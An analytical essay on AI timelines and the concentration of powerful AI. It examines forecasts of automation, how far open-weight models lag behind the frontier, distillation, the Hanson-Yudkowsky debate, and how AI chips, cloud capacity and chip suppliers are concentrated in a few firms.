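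Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI. A model cannot get a medical licence by improving itself, and a better algorithm does not shorten the time a drug needs to show its side effects. They also doubt that a superintelligence could talk officials into lifting the restrictions. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander objects that evolution had no reason to bring humans to the limit of either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability comes from tools as much as from biology, and that a trained team with simple software can already forecast almost as well as is possible.

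The case for fast adoption is strong for work that people do entirely on computers, such as software, design and much of accounting, but much weaker where the law requires a person to make the decision or where something has to happen in the physical world. Self-driving cars still meet resistance, even though Kapoor and colleagues describe them as safer than human drivers. Growth of 30 percent a year would require growth in construction, transport and health care as well as desk work, so AI could take over most office work by 2036 without bringing the economy near that rate.

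### Erdil's later dates

All this assumes that AI able to do any remote job will arrive soon. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median arrival date of roughly 2045 for such AI, and a 30 percent chance that it would arrive within ten years.

Erdil used the trend in revenue to track how much work AI actually does. By his estimate, people whose jobs could be done remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. An AI industry that did all of this work should earn a similar amount. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

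He also estimated how much computing power the work would take. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much as the human brains it replaced, which he put at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹, equal to only four million brains. On current price trends, it would take another 20 years before spending $10 trillion a year bought about ten times the capacity of all human brains. He thought better software was unlikely to remove the need for so many chips, because AI research requires chips for experiments.

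Revenue growth has not slowed so far. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew in the first half of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The two companies were on course for more than $200 billion a year by December. If that figure then doubled every year, it would reach Erdil's $20 trillion, a hundred times as much, in under seven years, around 2033. Erdil had also expected revenue per chip to stay flat or fall by the end of the decade, but the rental price of an H100, an indirect guide to what a chip can earn, rose by half in about six months.

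Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 2040, about five years earlier than before. In early 2025, his median forecast for American economic growth above 5 percent a year was 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

### What today's methods may lack

Erdil thinks enough chips and data would eventually automate all remote work. Other critics think no amount of either would be enough without a new kind of method, and they most often mention two missing abilities.

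One possible gap in current AI is continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. After six months in an office, it can consult its notes, but it has not built up skill as a human colleague would. Another possible gap is a world model, an internal picture of how physical things behave that lets a person or an animal predict what an action will do. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that text contains too little of this knowledge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks match patterns and cannot reason reliably with abstract rules unless developers add other components.

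Some earlier predictions by LeCun and Marcus have clearly failed. LeCun said in January 2022 that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, but Wiblin notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index then rose steadily until 2024 and has risen two to three times faster since.

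The programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his mind much faster. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that a powerful alien tool was transforming his profession. As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or world models in between. More data, more compute and reinforcement learning had simply made errors rarer. Small changes in the error rate matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent with a 1 percent chance of failing at each step completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

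So coding agents became useful without either of the supposedly essential abilities. But code suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check it. Sceptics now have a better case about work that computers can't check. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains.

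Theahura's answer is to pay enough people to record themselves doing whatever AI cannot yet do, and to train the next model on the recordings. That might work for an office routine, but less well for skills that take years to build in one workplace. Another answer is that automated researchers will find the missing method themselves. However, the agents in Owen and Bye's test did badly at inventing new methods, although the test covered only one technique and its results are early.

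If the critics are right about continual learning, adoption will be slower too. Firms would have to do more of the slow work of fitting an AI into their organisations if it could not learn a job by doing it, as a new employee can. But the lack of continual learning would rule out the capability before the end of 2036 only if it lasted the full ten years. That is long enough for a major advance, since the transformer was invented less than ten years ago.

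## The case that powerful AI will not stay with a few firms

Even if powerful AI arrives soon, a few companies may not stay in control of it if other developers can copy it quickly. This argument is older than today's language models, but most of the evidence for it comes from open-weight models, which have been a few months behind the best closed models (those that customers can use only through the developer's own service).

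### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether one AI project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a company that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones secret, uses them to make better ones, and emerges only when it can undercut almost every industry. He thought anyone who doubted that plan should also doubt that a small AI team could do the same. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He lost most of his funding in the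 early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference largely to what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. A better computer mouse did little to improve the minds of Engelbart's engineers, whereas an AI that redesigns itself becomes a better designer. He expected this process either to peter out or to "go FOOM", by which he meant a leap within weeks or hours. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his argument that steady growth between those extremes would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

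Hanson also listed what decides how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if past wins make the next win easier. It shrinks if competitors can see each other's work or need each other's products. He thought the pioneers of farming and industry had gained less over their rivals than the winners of earlier transitions mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

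A decade later, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson based his case on "lumpiness", meaning how far progress comes in a few large packages instead of many small ones. In most research, small innovations supply most of the value, and he saw no sign that AI was different. Yudkowsky had offered as a counterexample AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that improved enormously without human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are.

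Hanson named evidence that would shift his view. Two big lumps of progress in a row would count for more than one. Unusually uneven citations in machine learning would also count, because the spread of citations between major and minor papers has nearly the same shape in most fields, so a lumpier field should stand out. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said the same of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains, which would suggest that a single design change can matter a great deal.

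Commenters on Overcoming Bias pointed out that companies keep valuable research secret, so nobody can cite it. They also argued that self-improvement may have a threshold that AI has not reached, in which case past progress is a poor guide to future progress. That objection is hard to answer because no test could settle it before AI reaches the threshold.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were arguably the kind of large, single advance Hanson had in mind. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a capable open-weight one, R1, only four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* A large advance therefore gave only a short lead, and knowledge leaking to other companies did more to shorten that lead than the size of the advance did.

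Hanson was arguing against a single dominant project, so his view is consistent with five companies a few months apart, which would still be "a few firms". He also thought human-level AI was a century or more away, so people who expect powerful AI both to arrive early and to spread widely can cite him only for the spread.

### How capability spreads

Published methods are the easiest to copy. Even an unpublished method leaves clues, because a product shows rivals that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing it within seven months. But a company that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to make further progress.

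Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them, including the results of failed experiments, which few companies publish. Some have left OpenAI for smaller developers such as Mistral in France. However, researchers move to the richest companies too. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Training on another model's outputs, usually called distillation, probably helps followers most. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's maker has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. The amount of data needed is modest. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.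 Small copies perform much worse than the original. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

Someone who stole a model's parameters would skip all this work. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would need chips to run the model but not the far larger number needed to develop it. Theft is also the only one of these routes that could give someone a model its developer had never released or described.

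Finally, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so even developers that copy nothing can eventually reach it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell about fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar finding from 2025, that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

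The same study is also good evidence against powerful AI spreading widely. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance, and the best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Keeping up with the leader therefore took much more compute, even though reaching an older level of performance took much less. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It expects copying methods and hiring to help followers less, because the leaders benefit from those as well. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

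### Measuring the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the Epoch Capabilities Index many times from resampled test results. They considered the best model not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

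That rule is generous, and if the open-weight model's central score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months. By 1 September 2026 the gap on the index was 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

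The newest figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses a different index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. A single reading can therefore make open models look closer or further behind depending on the week.

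*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) used a trend line drawn in June to predict, half-jokingly, that open-source models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on that date. Across 18 separate benchmarks, however, Dborin found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months.

The lag is longer on tests that developers have not seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model appeared about two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's set, which included non-public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with lags of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Some developers probably tune their models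 to well-known tests. Four months is therefore nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

### The Chinese developers

Open-weight AI is now largely Chinese. Nine of the ten models from January 2025 to August 2026 in the timeline of key releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) came from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The best American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places 177 days behind the frontier. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that European companies were 6 to 12 months behind in late 2025. So far, powerful AI has mostly been in the hands of about a dozen companies in two countries.

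Moonshot's Kimi K3 did the most to cast doubt on a safe American lead. It came out on 16 July 2026 and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, prompting the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government institutes reported weaker results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a set of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it.

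American officials and companies say that such models owe much to distillation. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that he had given no evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, which suggests that it played a limited role at most. In September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

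If Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American models, American companies could widen the gap by restricting access to them. If it depends more on local research, chips matter more. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, Chinese chip production could catch up, well before 2036.

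### The models nobody outside can use

All these comparisons start from the day a company released its model. Leading companies finish their models before release and hold some back for safety or competitive reasons. Suppose the company with the best closed model uses it internally for three months before releasing it, while the best open-weight developer publishes at once. A public lag of four months would then be an actual lag of seven. Followers also hold models back, so the correction is the difference between the two delays, which outsiders do not know.

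Outsiders also cannot see how fast the leader is moving when it keeps models unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it, because they cannot query it to collect its answers.

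### What four months is worth

A lag in calendar time means more when progress is faster. The distance between leader and follower, counted in months of progress at today's pace, is the lag multiplied by the speed-up:

| Pace of progress | Four-month lag | Eight-month lag, as on CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 months of progress | 8 months |
| Three times today's | 12 months | 24 months |
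| Ten times today's | 40 months | 80 months |

At the tenfold pace, a follower four months behind the leader would be behind by forty months of progress at today's pace. Forty months before December 2026, the best public model was GPT-4. The follower would trail the leader in ability by at least as much as GPT-4 trails the best models of December 2026, since progress was slower in those years than it is now.

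The table's figures hold only if the follower speeds up too and goes through every stage four months after the leader. It might not if it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. If the leader moves at three times today's pace and the follower stays at today's, the gap grows by two months of progress every month, so an initial gap of four months reaches 28 after a year. On the other hand, followers could use AI to work out the leader's methods, and open-weight models would give even small teams some of that help. The lag could then shrink in calendar time even as the leader accelerated. Nobody has observed competition at anything like these speeds, so whether the lag would grow or shrink is a guess.

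### First to build, or able to use

The first company to build a system may not be the only one able to use it a year later. OpenAI alone built GPT-4, and an open-weight model took more than a year to match it. Other developers had usable reasoning models within months of the first one. In both cases, many people eventually had something similar.

Wide use later on is not guaranteed. It depends on someone continuing to publish strong models, and companies change their minds about doing so. Meta championed open models in 2024 and then moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has recently shown signs of doing the same. Users also need enough computing power to run the models they download, and a few firms own most of that computing power.

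If open-weight developers stay within a year of the frontier, the first transformative system will not remain exclusive for long. A hospital or a small country could use a system a year behind the frontier, and the economy could change almost as much as if everyone had the newest version. Military and political power, however, depend on being ahead of rivals. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, anyone using the year-old system would be behind the leader by what would now take ten years.

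## How much of the money, chips and models a few firms hold

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

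Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's researchers use the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers report to estimate how many chips of each type those suppliers delivered. They divide the chips among buyers using company accounts, remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and press reports of large orders. To add up different chips, they convert each type into H100-equivalents based on peak speed. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the researchers run the calculation many times with different plausible values and report the middle result.

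Peak speed is only a rough guide to what a chip achieves in practice. The ownership figures also include chips that have not yet been installed. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if a chip takes three months to install, or about 12 million if it takes six.

### Who uses the chips

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who builds frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI's ownership figures count those chips under the companies that rent them out, such as Amazon. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Both also use chips to run large AI systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see, and Google rents chips to cloud customers.

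Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), written in September, therefore estimates how much compute each frontier developer had available at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's chips, with a guess at DeepMind's share |
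| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's chips, with a guess at the laboratory's share |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable. OpenAI said its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and the researchers converted this into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, came to 1.64 million chips. Both figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to a quarter.

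Much less is known about Google DeepMind. The researchers assume that 69 percent of the 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned were running, which gives 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its capacity serves the cloud business. The researchers guess that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of that half, because businesses use them through Google's cloud, and 57 percent of the other half. The average is 46 percent, or just under 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Both shares are largely guesswork, so the top of the interval is two and a half times the bottom.

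The estimate of Anthropic's capacity comes from its rival OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. OpenAI may have overestimated Anthropic's capacity, or Anthropic may have added most of it late in the year and paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

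Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but Google's own laboratory may have had less available to it than OpenAI did. The estimated ranges for the two laboratories overlap so much that outsiders cannot tell which had more.

The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concluded in May that the five together probably used less than half the world's AI compute. Slower installation would raise their share, but Google and Meta would also have fewer working chips, so by a rough calculation the share would still be just under half. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics.

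The world has enough chips for a sixth or seventh developer to compete. But hyperscalers own much of the capacity that frontier developers don't use, and a newcomer would have to outbid the hyperscalers' existing customers for it.

### Tenants and landlords

Access to chips can also shift quickly between firms. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, and part of the second for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Google, which already owned more compute than any other company, agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, starting in October. xAI develops frontier models itself, so its parent company is supplying two of its rivals.

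AI developers and the companies that rent computing to them depend on each other. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies can finance the data centres because Anthropic has promised to pay for them. A cloud company that cut off such a large customer would be left with very expensive, empty buildings. By November Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half of that falls due by the end of 2030.

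How a developer divides its chips between research and customers also matters, especially if AI takes over AI research. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 computing budget on research. A company with fewer chips can therefore run as many AI systems doing research as a larger rival if it has fewer customers to serve.

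### What the companies spend and earn

Four of the hyperscalers planned in October to put $720 to 740 billion into capital spending in 2026, meaning long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their plans:

| Company | Plan for 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
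| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter total, and the rest went to its other businesses. The count excludes spending by Oracle, other cloud companies and SpaceX.

The four companies have long paid for investment out of their profits, but they have much less room to do so than a year ago. Their free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion in the twelve months before. For Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the third quarter. Investors have noticed, and Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day although its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech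 earnings are a crucial report card*).

OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller. Both prefer to publish a run rate, which extends the revenue of a recent period over a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026), and four such quarters would total only $67 billion. When a company grows this fast, its run rate is always well above its actual revenue over the past year.

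OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its own target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Earlier reports had put the figure about $20 billion higher, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Together the two companies bring in about $131 billion a year, well short of the more than $200 billion implied by their growth in the first half of 2026 and less than a fifth of what the four hyperscalers plan to invest.

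The two firms count cloud sales differently, so their run rates are not quite comparable. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and records Amazon's cut as a cost. OpenAI has counted only its own share of similar sales through Microsoft. Early in 2026 OpenAI estimated that its own method would reduce Anthropic's run rate, then $30 billion, by $8 billion. If the same proportion held in October, Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $59 billion by OpenAI's method, still ahead of OpenAI.

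Anthropic and OpenAI have both needed outside money to keep up. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market flotation ever. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, though it reportedly still has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If investors stopped funding them, the number of frontier developers could fall for financial rather than technical reasons. Google and Meta could carry on longer because their advertising businesses pay for their research.

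### Measuring concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's share, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of firm i, written as a fraction. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the index is 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, in this case 3.3. A monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms.

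Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the industry, from the models down to the minerals in the chips. The last column converts some of the results into equal-sized holders:

| What the holders share | Index | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on one platform, by developer | about 1,150 | 9 |
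| Cloud services, by company | 1,410 | 7 |
| Fast memory for AI chips, by company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

On these figures, many firms make models, a moderate number provide cloud services, and two countries produce nearly all the frontier models. The country figure for 2026, 5,539, is uncertain because it covers only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68. The index for those counts is between 4,000 and 4,200, which is lower than the 2026 figure but still more than twice the official threshold.

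The low score for developers is the most misleading number in the table because it counts every release equally. A company that publishes ten middling models gets ten times the share of a company that publishes only the best one. Suppose 20 companies each release eight models in a year. The index would be 500, which indicates low concentration, even if only one of those 160 models could do the work of an AI researcher and its developer had a monopoly on the ability that matters most.

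Measuring use instead of releases helps only a little. The usage figure, about 66 percent for Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, covers only activity on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. It does not include people who use ChatGPT directly or businesses that buy from Anthropic. The cloud figure has a similar weakness because it measures revenue from all cloud services, not just AI compute.

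The result also depends on what counts as the market. If it is only the five frontier developers, Epoch AI's estimates of their compute give a concentration index of about 2,200, which is highly concentrated. If it is all the AI compute running in the world, the index falls to about 330, assuming that many small users share the rest. Competition authorities can often define a market by asking what customers would switch to if the price rose, but that test does not work for transformative AI because nobody knows yet how good a model has to be before a slightly weaker one is no substitute.

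### The suppliers behind all of them

Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that competing models can run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, so a wide choice of products can hide dependence on a few suppliers. The number of suppliers shrinks at almost every step up the supply chain towards the chip factory.

The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Factories in Taiwan, chiefly TSMC's, make about 92 percent of the most advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply this memory, and the largest of the three has about 57 percent of the market. TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins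 the memory to the processor.

Nvidia designs most of the finished chips. Akimitsu gives a single firm 86 percent of the market for AI accelerators, and that share alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration at 7,400 or more. Epoch AI's estimates suggest a smaller share for Nvidia of about 65 percent, or 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The difference may arise because Epoch AI includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A company that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia, but it still needs advanced memory and packaging.

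These suppliers could do more damage by stopping deliveries than by raising prices. The effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of the product's cost. China produces about 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in some chips. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would make the chip less than 1 percent more expensive, but a manufacturer that could get no gallium could not make the chip. In 2023 China began to require licences for gallium exports, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States.

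Akimitsu notes that a large market share may not bring that kind of power if rivals can enter easily or if the buyer is powerful too. Nvidia's largest customers are among the richest companies in the world. ASML and TSMC are harder to replace than Nvidia. American competition law cannot create a second ASML, so governments use export controls and subsidies instead. China has gone furthest to find substitutes. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power there, at least on paper, after tighter American rules interrupted Nvidia's sales.

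Adding Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers to the eight frontier developers and hyperscalers gives fourteen companies, based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. "A few technology firms" describes fairly well who would train the first transformative system, but several other firms could delay it. Google comes closest to being able to build such a system alone, since it trains models, designs chips and owns more compute than anyone else. It still depends on other companies for the factories, memory and chipmaking machines needed to make advanced chips.

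## Whether computing power can keep growing

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. This capacity roughly tripled each year, and the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Epoch AI converts these power figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The world's total AI computing power grew more slowly, about threefold in 2025.

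Some outside analysts forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power. Both have also contracted for much more. Anthropic agreed in April to take about 3.5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027, according to Quartz (2026). In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, more than five times the capacity it had at the end of 2025, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

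Even so, OpenAI's plans imply slower growth after 2027. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 and told investors it was planning 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. If it has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 30 at the end of 2030, its power will have grown by about 36 percent a year. If its power kept tripling as before, it would reach about 150 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

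### When the largest developers run out of room

A developer can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. Josh You of Epoch AI worked out how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep doing that. He estimates that the two together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

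share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

In practice the pattern would become hard to sustain sooner. If the two firms held two of every three chips in the world, a year later their two would have become eight and the world's three would have become nine, so everyone else would still have one. From then on, the rest of the world's compute would have to shrink for the two firms to keep quadrupling theirs. At these growth rates, they would reach that point in a little over four years. If all five frontier developers grew this fast from the 38 percent they probably used at the end of 2025, they would need every working AI chip in the world in under three and a half years.

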